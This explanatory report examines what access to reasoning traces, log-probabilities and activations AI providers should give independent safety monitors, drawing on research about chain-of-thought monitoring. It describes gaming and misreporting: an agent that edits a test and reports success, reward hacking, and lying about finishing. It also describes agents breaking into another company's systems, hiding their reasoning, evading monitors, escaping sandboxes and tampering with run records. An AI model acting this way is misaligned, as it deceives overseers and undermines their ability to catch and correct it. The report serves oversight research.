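# What access frontier AI labs should owe third-party safety monitors

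## What is a third-party monitor, and what does it see today?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Companies and public bodies use agents to write software, answer customers and search records. Many of them rent the model from a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the model, runs it for others and sells access through a programming interface. The deployer is the company or public body that uses an agent built on a rented model.

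The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence. Good monitoring lets people catch mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies. Monitorability depends on how much evidence the monitor has, so an agent that is easy to monitor with its full record can be hard to monitor with only half of it.

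A third-party monitor is a person, firm or program, independent of the provider, that watches an agent's runs for unsafe behaviour. Usually another language model reads the runs, because agents produce far more text than people can read. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains why human review cannot keep up by citing Anthropic's investigation of a set of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, which covered 481 million transcripts. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the monitoring model reviews the agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and one aim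 is to block an action before it does harm.

A monitor can be fully independent of the provider, legally and financially, and still depend on it for evidence. The provider runs the model, so the provider decides which traces of the model's work leave its servers.

### How an agent run works

An agent run is a loop, and its steps are much the same whichever company's model sits inside.

1. The deployer's software sends the model an instruction, along with background material and a list of the tools it may use.
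2. The model writes text for itself, working out what to do. This text is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought.
3. The model requests a tool call. It names a tool and supplies the inputs, for instance a command to run in a terminal. Often the deployer's own software then carries out the call, though providers also host some tools, such as web search, on their own servers.
4. The tool returns a result, such as the contents of a file or an error message, and this goes back to the model.
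5. The model reads the result and returns to step 2. When it judges the task finished, it writes a closing message to the user.

Steps 3 and 4 produce the tool log, a record of every tool call the agent made, with its inputs, results and times. If the tools run on the deployer's machines, the deployer can keep this log itself and share it with anyone it chooses.

Step 2 is different because the model produces its reasoning on the provider's servers. The provider can send the customer the trace as the model wrote it, a reasoning summary (a shorter version rewritten by a model), or an encrypted trace that only the provider can decrypt.

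Two further signals arise whenever the model writes anything at all, whether reasoning, a tool call or a message. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often about the length of a short word. At each position it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software then picks one. The log-probability is the logarithm of that probability. A token the model was certain of has a log-probability of 0, a token with a probability of one half has −0.69, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred has −4.61. The log-probabilities of a passage add up, so that for tokens x₁ to xₙ

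log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

A monitor that has these numbers can tell which words the model wrote with confidence and where it nearly wrote something else.

Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way to those probabilities. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes them as vectors that encode the model's internal state but that humans cannot interpret directly. To use them, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that scores activations for a property such as deception. One simple way to build a probe is to average the activations from examples that have the property, then subtract the average from examples that lack it. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a new activation scores higher the further it lies along that direction.

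Researchers classify access by how much of the model's internals it includes. With black-box access, an outsider sees only the model's outputs, such as messages and tool calls. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the reasoning trace or log-probabilities. White-box access covers all the model's internals, including its activations and its weights, the numbers set during training. The boundaries are loose. For example, a customer who gets a summary of the model's reasoning has slightly more than black-box access, and how much more depends on the summary.

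### A failing test

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on its billing software. An automated test fails because the billing code calculates an invoice total of 119.99 instead of 120.00. A developer tells the agent to fix the failing test and goes to lunch. The agent reads the code, changes the expected total in the test file to 119.99 and runs the tests again. They pass. The agent reports that it has fixed the failing test and that all tests now pass. The billing code hasn't changed, so customers still receive invoices that are a penny too low.

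A monitor that sees only the closing message has no reason for alarm, since every statement in it is true. The tool log shows one edit, to a test file, and none to the billing code. Any competent monitor would flag this. But tests are sometimes wrong, and an engineer who finds a wrong expected figure should correct it. The log can be identical whether the edit was an honest correction or a way to avoid fixing the billing code.

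The reasoning trace may show why the model made the edit. If the model wrote that the rounding error was hard to find and that changing the expected figure would be quicker, the monitor can tell that the edit was a shortcut. If it wrote that the tax rules call for rounding down, the edit was at least in good faith. But it may have written nothing relevant. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, recommends further work on reading traces for the intent to misbehave, and acknowledges that the method misses some misbehaviour.

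When a monitor sees a summary instead of the trace, whether it notices a problem depends on what the summarising model kept. "Changed the test to match the function's output" keeps the clue, but "Resolved the failing test" omits it, and the monitor can't tell that anything is missing. If the trace is encrypted, the monitor can learn little more than that the model reasoned.

Log-probabilities would add narrower information, showing how likely the model was to make each choice. For example, the model might have given the test file a probability of 0.55 and the billing code 0.40 (−0.60 and −0.92 as logarithms) when the agent named the file to edit. The monitor would then learn that the choice was close, and that the same agent might well have repaired the code on another run. That would help it estimate how often the behaviour will recur, but it is poor evidence of motive.

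Activations could give evidence of a model's motive even where the model wrote nothing down. Rewriting the test is an example of reward hacking, in which a model meets the measure of success without doing what people wanted. Goodfire found a direction in models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, built probes on it, and reports that the probes caught instances that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed. It also found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs across three open models and three benchmarks for agents. That range should not be applied directly to work on a company's billing software, because the behaviour it covers includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions, which models do when they are being tested. Goodfire could do this work because anyone can download the weights of the models it studied, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max.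 Outsiders can put a probe on a rented model only if the provider allows it.

### Three kinds of outsider

The phrase "third-party access" covers people who want different things. The closest to the failing test is a monitor that the deployer hires to watch its agents live. Apollo Research, a British organisation known for testing whether models scheme against their developers, sells one called Watcher. When Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was changing from a non-profit project to a public benefit corporation, it gave growing market demand as a reason and said that a separate product team would start with agent monitoring. To stop an action, a live monitor needs evidence within seconds, and it needs it for every run, including the thousands in which nothing happens. If the provider withholds information from the deployer, the monitor can't see it either.

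Independent researchers study runs after they have ended. Transluce, a research organisation, offers a tool called Docent for searching and analysing records of agent behaviour. The most demanding case so far was METR's investigation of an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts with their raw chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up without permission. METR had to use AI to read it all. It spent roughly $400,000 in credits, and OpenAI raised METR's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the final visit.

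For such work, a gap in the record matters much more than a week's delay. Some researchers also need to intervene on the model itself, which even a complete archive of past runs doesn't allow. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), from Transluce, lists questions he would like to ask of a model under study, such as whether its chain of thought affects its answer or merely rationalises one it had already reached. He proposes answering them by changing the input, altering activations or retraining the model, then measuring what changes in the outputs or activations.

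An embedded evaluator works inside the lab and tests its models, safeguards and monitors. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) set out claims for such an evaluator to check, beginning with coverage (whether monitors run wherever the lab uses agents internally), capability (whether they would detect an agent running out of control) and trust (whether anyone can rely on the monitors, which labs often build from their own internal models). To check these claims, the evaluator has to see how the lab has built its system. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) had access to OpenAI's internal codebase and its monitors' prompts and configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November a pilot in which six people from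 Apollo are to spend four months inside the company.

Apollo thus both sells live monitoring and works as an embedded evaluator. Its staff inside OpenAI may see information that is unavailable to its product running at a customer's site. Access therefore has to depend on the role and the task, as a list of approved organisations would not be enough.

### What the provider's interface returns

A deployer's monitor learns about the inside of a model only through the provider's interface. OpenAI and Anthropic document their interfaces publicly, and the table shows what a paying customer gets by default or can request, as of mid to late 2026 unless otherwise dated.

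| Signal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | Not in readable form; encrypted copy on request | Not in readable form since Claude 4; encrypted copy in a "signature" field. Full text in rare cases, through the sales team (October 2025) |
| Reasoning summary | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | On request, for the text of messages | Not offered (as of 2025) |
| Activations | No | No |
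| Tool records | Tool calls; on request, results from several tools that OpenAI hosts | Tool calls; the deployer holds the results of tools it runs itself |

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide written around the older models o3 and o4-mini, says that users see reasoning tokens only in summarised form. A developer can also ask for an encrypted version, which the developer's software sends back with the next request so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning without OpenAI having to store the conversation. The specification also includes a field for reasoning in clear text, but a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, says this field is for GPT-OSS, the models whose weights OpenAI has published.

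Log-probabilities are available for less of the output than the entry suggests. OpenAI's API reference lists the option for the text of the assistant's messages, but lists no equivalent for reasoning or tool calls. In the failing-test case, if the model supports the option, a monitor could find out how confident the model was in the words "all tests now pass", but not how close it came to choosing a different file, which would be more useful to know.

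OpenAI returns a good deal of information about tool use. Customers can request the sources behind a web search, the output of code that the model ran on OpenAI's servers, the results of file searches, and the images from a session in which the model operated a computer. But when a long run approaches the limit on how much text the model can take in, the interface can compact the earlier part into a shorter form, which OpenAI returns encrypted. Even if the deployer logged everything that went into the compacted item, its monitor cannot tell what the agent kept and what it dropped.

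Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but starting with Claude 4, the company switched to returning a summary. The sample code in its developer guide, *Extended thinking*, now tells developers to expect "summarized thinking blocks". The October 2025 version of the guide explained that a different model writes the summary, that the thinking model never sees it, and that customers who needed the full text could contact Anthropic's sales team. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* describes the same summary and the same encrypted field for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.

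Customers do not always realise this. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the blogger Patrick McCanna reports that he tried to read the reasoning that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had saved to his disk. He found a 600-character signature and no text. Although the file was on his machine, Anthropic held the key. His title overstates the case, since the documentation labels the summaries it describes as summaries, but anyone who had planned to audit agents from those logs would have been just as surprised.

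Google's interface for its Gemini models followed a similar pattern in 2025. It offered summaries of the model's thoughts, encrypted "thought signatures" to carry reasoning from one turn to the next, and an option for log-probabilities. Providers' reasons for this approach include safety and the fear of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's model to copy that model's abilities.

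A monitor hired by the billing company would have the instruction, the tool log, the closing message and a summary of unknown accuracy. It would probably catch the edit to the test. To judge whether the edit was a dodge or an honest correction, it would have to rely on the summary, which comes from a model that neither the monitor nor the billing company controls.

### What the lab's own monitor sees

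Monitors inside the labs see more than third-party monitors do. In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that the system ran on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model and analysed the agents' tool use and internal reasoning before sending suspicious cases to people.

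By October the company had added to this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for detecting misaligned or unauthorised behaviour early enough for someone to step in before an incident grows. Layer 0 is a set of activation probes, layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The order makes sense on grounds of cost. A probe is a small calculation on numbers the model has already produced, so a lab can afford to run it very widely, whereas a model that reads transcripts costs real money for each one. An agent costs more still, but it can use tools to look for further evidence, while a simple reviewer has only the transcript.

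In the failing-test example, OpenAI's access differs clearly from the hired monitor's at the bottom of the stack. A probe for reward hacking, if OpenAI has one, could score the run while the agent was still deciding which file to open. A reviewer like the one from March would see the reasoning as the model wrote it, alongside the edit. Anthropic has also used internals that its customers never see. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations into readable text and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Although this was an audit rather than live monitoring, it shows that a model's internals can hold safety-relevant information that is missing from the text it writes.

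Seeing more does not guarantee that a monitor works well, and outsiders have little means of checking. The research institute GovAI examined what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about offline monitoring, which reviews an agent's actions after it has taken them. Both labs test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain the sort of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything its employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI asks both companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach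 human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also asks them to make the synthetic attacks realistic, because the two figures based on them are otherwise meaningless.

The monitoring layers in OpenAI's account cover internal traffic, meaning the agents that the company itself runs. The account treats outside use of its Astra models separately, so the same probes and investigators may not cover every customer's coding agent. The provider still has the technical means to monitor customers' runs as well as its own, because its servers compute the activations and log-probabilities and generate the raw trace for both. A parity rule would give outside monitors the same signals as the provider's own monitors for the same traffic, so its effect would depend on what the provider chooses to monitor.

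The missing signals also may not change many verdicts. *Rogue AI agents*, a forum post by an interpretability researcher, describes a UK AISI test in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, invented identities to sway the project's human maintainer and then tried to hide what it had done. Ordinary security monitoring caught it. The researcher still doubts that surface-level monitoring will be enough for companies whose agents can reach their infrastructure, finances and customers, but the episode is also evidence against that view, because the agent's actions alone were enough to expose it.

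So the provider has or can compute evidence about a customer's agent that the customer's chosen monitor cannot get, and so far the provider alone decides how much of it to share. How much of that evidence does it owe, to which of the three kinds of outsider, and on what terms? The answer depends first on how much each signal improves a monitor's performance, starting with the reasoning trace, which providers used to share.

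## How much does reading an agent's reasoning help a monitor?

As in the failing-test example, a reasoning trace can reveal a motive that the tool log does not show, because a model usually works out what to do, and why, before it acts. A live monitor that reads the trace may also learn of a plan before the agent carries it out.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect reasoning traces to be revealing. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding their final answers. If they don't also grade the reasoning, training favours whatever thoughts help the model reach a rewarded answer, and omitting incriminating thoughts earns no extra reward.

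On hard tasks, a model may have to think in text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases this argument on the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer produces each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. It can look back at activations from earlier tokens, but each such step also moves up the stack, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can take. A 100-layer network can do at most 100 layers of computation in sequence before it has to write a token. That token then goes back in at the bottom of the stack, and the reasoning can continue. The text acts as working memory, and the model has to use it for any plan that needs a long chain of reasoning, as a sophisticated cyberattack probably would.

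When a task is easy, a model may still reason aloud, but only from habit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes monitoring that relies on this habit as less robust, though still able to catch things that a monitor would otherwise miss. The billing company would be relying on it, because changing 120.00 to 119.99 in a test file takes no long chain of reasoning.

### OpenAI's measurements

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, is the most thorough attempt to measure how much reasoning traces help a monitor. It measures monitorability by how well a monitor predicts a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is cheating. The result depends on the monitor as well as the agent. If an agent reasons in French and the monitor can't read French, the agent is unmonitorable to that monitor, however openly it reasons. The team built 13 evaluations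 covering 24 environments and used three methods to establish the correct answers for grading monitors.

In an intervention evaluation, researchers change one thing in the agent's input and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the agent. A simple version adds a note to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor favours answer D. More realistic versions add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, or say that the user wrote an anecdote the agent has to judge. The scoring allows for agents that would have picked D anyway. Suppose an agent picks D in 25 per cent of runs without the note and 85 per cent with it. The note must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, so the monitor gets the full detection score if it reports influence in at least 0.60/0.85, or about 71 per cent, of the runs in which the agent saw the note and picked D.

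Process evaluations use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solution methods, each relying on a particular theorem or principle. An agent that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of these methods, so the monitor should be able to find signs of it.

Outcome-property evaluations rely on a fact about the result. For example, the researchers set a coding task that requires a running time no legitimate program can achieve. If the tests pass anyway, the agent must have tampered with them. In other environments, the researchers ask the agent to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's codebase while doing ordinary work, or give it broken tools and check whether it admits that it could not finish.

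The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of bad runs the monitor flags) × (share of good runs it leaves alone).

A monitor that flags at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Guan and colleagues preferred this metric to plain accuracy because accuracy shifts with how often an agent misbehaves, so it can't be used to compare a well-behaved model with a badly behaved one. The intervention tests use an adjusted version. The process tests have no clear negative cases, so they measure only detection.

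The main monitor was GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort. Its scores were middling when it saw only the agent's actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer) and much higher when it saw only the reasoning, at every level of effort the agent used. It generally did best when it saw everything. Apart from the summary, a hired monitor today gets only the actions, which produced the worst scores of the three.

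The gain varied. Of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least informative reasoning and relatively informative actions. Monitors were bad at spotting flattery when agents judged users' anecdotes. In some runs of the broken-tools tests, the agent lied about finishing and its trace gave no sign of the lie, probably because such a lie takes no planning. In the other outcome-property tests, the misses the team examined seemed to come from wrong labels rather than from monitors missing misbehaviour.

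Longer reasoning generally made agents easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at high effort and get an agent with similar capability that is easier to monitor. The team calls the extra computation and any small loss of capability a monitorability tax. A deployer can already accept this tax, but if its monitor can't read the reasoning trace, the deployer pays for extra text that the provider keeps to itself.

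Traces also helped weaker monitors, which matters to an outside firm that has to run a cheap model to keep up with the traffic. A weaker monitor's scores rose when it used more computation on each run, and they rose faster if it could read the agent's reasoning. The firm therefore gets more for the money it spends on monitoring if it has access to the traces.

The researchers then asked the agent follow-up questions after it had finished, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while keeping its original reasoning in context. The monitor's scores improved when it saw the reasoning behind the reply, especially for agents that had reasoned briefly. Seeing only the reply helped less. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users but reveal more in their reasoning. A hired monitor could arrange for the deployer to ask the same questions, but it would see only the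 replies, which are less revealing.

OpenAI produced these results by testing mostly its own models and using only its own models as monitors. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a writing style shared by agents and monitors may have raised the scores of OpenAI's agents. Outsiders have had trouble checking this. When METR ran its own comparison, in which agents had to complete a hidden side task without the monitor noticing, OpenAI asked it to use only OpenAI monitors on GPT-5 transcripts with visible reasoning. METR therefore could not test how well another company's monitor reads GPT-5's reasoning, the position most third-party monitors are in.

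### What a modest gain is worth

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so small differences between monitors can have large effects. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, and 10 of those runs involve serious misbehaviour. The table compares three hypothetical monitors.

| Monitor | Bad runs caught | False-alarm rate | False flags | Share of flags that are real | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
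| Baseline | 6 of 10 | 1% | about 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.59 |
| Better detection only | 9 of 10 | 1% | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.89 |
| Better detection, fewer false alarms | 9 of 10 | 0.1% | about 100 | 8.3% | 0.90 |

If each flag takes a person ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 168 hours for the baseline monitor and about 18 for the last one. Most companies would not spend 168 hours. If staff can check only 100 randomly chosen flags, those will include an average of 0.6 bad runs with the baseline monitor and about eight with the last. If a monitor blocks actions as they happen, each false flag also interrupts an agent doing its job.

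The last two monitors have almost the same g-mean², although one produces ten times as many false flags. The score suits OpenAI's purpose of comparing models, but it hardly reflects the number of false flags, which determines whether a deployer can use a monitor at all. Reading the trace could plausibly reduce false flags, because a trace can contain evidence of innocent intent as well as bad intent. If the billing agent wrote that the tax rules call for rounding down, the monitor could let the edit pass.

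However, the study doesn't establish that this happens in ordinary use. Guan and colleagues did not set their monitors to a fixed false-alarm rate on normal traffic, and false alarms lowered scores in many of the outcome-property tests. They expect lower false-alarm rates in production, and report that false alarms from similar monitors have not been a major obstacle with OpenAI's internal coding agents. There is good evidence that traces help monitors catch more, but a deployer would have to measure on its own agents whether traces also cut false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, or by any particular amount.

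### Would a summary do?

All of these gains come from raw traces, but the billing company's monitor would get a summary. There is little evidence on whether summaries help monitors as much. Guan and colleagues left Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 out of their study because those models share only summarised reasoning. METR compared monitors that could see reasoning with monitors that saw neither a raw trace nor a summary, so its comparison doesn't show how much is lost by summarising.

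Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: internal activations, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. They expect each step away from the activations to risk losing information. A summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor could use to judge the model's confidence. It may also add unsupported claims or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was in the raw trace. But their experiments use only activations and raw traces from open models, and they leave the differences between traces and summaries to future work.

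Summaries take less work to read than long traces, and a summariser told to keep every sign of rule-breaking might even help a weak monitor by giving it less to read. It is unclear whether providers' summarisers do anything like this. The follow-up experiment gives some indirect reason to doubt it, because the text that models wrote for users revealed less than their reasoning did, and providers also write their summaries for users. Some customers do not get even a summary by default. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies expose to outsiders, reports that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the thinking text unless the developer changes the setting.

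A provider could easily run the missing experiment by showing the same monitor the raw trace, the summary or neither for a set of runs with known misbehaviour, then comparing the catches and false alarms. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of their datasets and the scoring code in April, so outsiders could try this on open models with summaries they write themselves. For a closed model, only the provider has both the raw traces and the summaries. If the monitor did nearly as well with the summary as with the raw trace, much of the dispute over access would disappear, so labs have an interest in showing this if it is true.

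### Faithful and monitorable

Guan and colleagues argue that a monitor doesn't need a trace to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the output. A common objection to relying on traces is that they may be unfaithful. But if the billing agent decided on the edit by some process that no one can read, then wrote "changing the test is quicker" as an afterthought, the monitor would still be right to flag the run, even though the trace would be unfaithful.

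Li and colleagues agree that the two properties are distinct and show that evidence for one does not establish the other. In their first study, open models analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. In one model, the researchers suppressed a direction in the activations that tracked whether the model had identified a vulnerability. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning had a real connection to the answer. Monitoring still failed. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer, yet it gave that model's analyses the exact correct grade only 42 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common grade would have scored 53 per cent. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case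 it accepted a claim that hidden null characters would cause a memory overflow, although all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

In the second study, a monitor could tell when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but so could a simple rule that looked only at the final answer. Reading the trace added no measurable benefit. Seven analyses of the model's internals also found no compact mechanism behind the behaviour, so the monitor's success is little evidence of whether the trace was faithful.

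The security study is more worrying for access policy because its jury had more information than a real monitor will ever have and still could not use it. The task required expert judgement of code, which is harder than spotting an agent that has written down its plan to cheat, so the result isn't evidence of a typical failure rate. Still, it means that a lab could give a weak monitor every trace and barely improve its monitoring.

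A model can also need to write out its reasoning to complete a task, yet omit the part that matters to a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) proposes levels of necessity instead of a yes-or-no distinction, and separates the steps a model took from the reason it behaved as it did. The billing agent might have to write several pages to find the rounding error, then choose to change the test without mentioning that choice. Similarly, AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models often did not reason about it in their traces.

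More text can make a monitor worse. One that treats a clean trace as proof of innocence would be more accurate without the trace. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research on this danger, and Guan and colleagues found a few cases during training in which an agent's final response fooled a monitor reading it.

### A fading signal

Traces are also becoming less useful. In May 2026 UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities. They expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless people intervened. By December, the institute's tests showed that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected.

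凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. If the same holds for other kinds of work, a model can now do nearly seven times as much thinking before it has to write anything a monitor could read.

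AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026 OpenAI described models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for monitoring, but AISI's finding undercut that reassurance within a year. AISI limits its finding to models given explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models omit content this way in real use.

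In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alert in 45 per cent of its attempts. The figure was 32 per cent for an unidentified model code-named DERWENT and less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

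The monitor in the 45 per cent test had no traces to read, so the figure shows how much worse actions-only monitoring has become, not whether reading traces still works. This decline makes reasoning more valuable to a hired monitor if the reasoning still contains useful information. The 40-minute result is evidence that it may contain less.

Models also increasingly take account of being watched. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. But when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own run records, their reasoning stayed transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had managed to alter the reasoning itself.

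OpenAI has studied what drives the decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, measures two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models do more without writing. The study gauges a base model, meaning a model before its later training, by its perplexity, which can be computed from log-probabilities:

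perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Labs spend large sums to lower it because doing so makes models generally more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking lower perplexity to chains of thought that are harder to monitor, and asks all frontier labs to publish how the two are related in their own models.

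Some architectural changes have a similar effect. A looped model, for example, runs the same layers several times before writing each token, so it can do longer chains of computation without writing them out. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared small models at different numbers of loops on eight tasks and found that changes in the length of the reasoning did not explain the changes in monitorability. A monitor therefore can't assume that a trace of normal length is as informative as it used to be. Press reports have linked Astra's performance to a new technique that may make its thinking less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), the company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says this was not intentional.

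Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, and training on text written by other models can each increase a model's control over its reasoning. Guan and colleagues were more hopeful in their earlier study, which followed two large reinforcement learning runs and found no lasting loss of monitorability, though they warned that two runs were limited evidence. Wang and colleagues describe their measures as imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as labs scale them up.

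Other causes look easier to avoid. Google examined a small training run in which the grader could see the model's thoughts. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden from the grader, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause.

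Some of the damage may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to please one. They tried it on three models whose traces researchers had deliberately degraded, and monitorability improved in all three. These were test models, and it is unclear whether a lab would accept the extra stage, or any resulting loss of performance, in a commercial product.

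### Should a duty of access depend on traces?

The decline can support opposite conclusions about access. One is that access is urgent and should not wait for a perfect rule, because traces are most useful now. AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile, particularly when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, and these cases include some of the most dangerous. Providers already generate the text, so sharing it with selected monitors would not require new research.

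On the other reading, a duty that names the reasoning trace will soon be outdated. A law that took three years to pass and come into force would apply to models several generations newer than today's. *Astra is hard to monitor*, written after the September release, predicts that within a year traces will very probably no longer serve the purpose OpenAI now relies on them for. A provider could then comply in full by handing over a few uninformative lines. Having to share whatever their models write might also lead labs to prefer models that write less, or tempt them to polish what outsiders will read.

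The second argument is a strong reason not to write "the reasoning trace" into a statute as all that labs owe, but a weak reason to deny monitors traces now, by contract or under a rule that can be revised. Monitors would benefit from the first run they read, even if traces later became less informative. That decline is also less inevitable than the argument implies, because labs choose the reasoning effort, the architecture and the rewards. If paying customers used traces every day, they would complain when a lab made them worse, whereas today a lab that does so faces little objection outside its own safety team. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, go further and argue that gains in capability must not come at the expense of scrutability.

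A monitor given access to an agent's reasoning would still need to know when to stop trusting it. OpenAI's tests can show this for some kinds of failure. When Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded a model for obscure reasoning, its traces shrank, in places to single filler words such as "Weasel", and its scores on the tests fell sharply. When they penalised it for mentioning three specific topics, only one of the 13 evaluations detected a small drop, which suggests that a lab publishing two or three favourable tests could miss or hide a narrow problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) goes into more detail, breaking reasoning-based monitoring into a sequence of five conditions and proposing a published indicator for each, so that readers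 can see which condition failed first.

A deployer could use such figures to decide how much freedom to give an agent. If a new model scored lower than the older one, the deployer could require human approval for more actions or keep using the older model. Traces will probably fail first on short, simple actions like the edit to the billing test, which a model can take without writing any reasoning first. For those, a monitor will need evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes, perhaps from probes on its activations.

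## What do log-probabilities and activations add?

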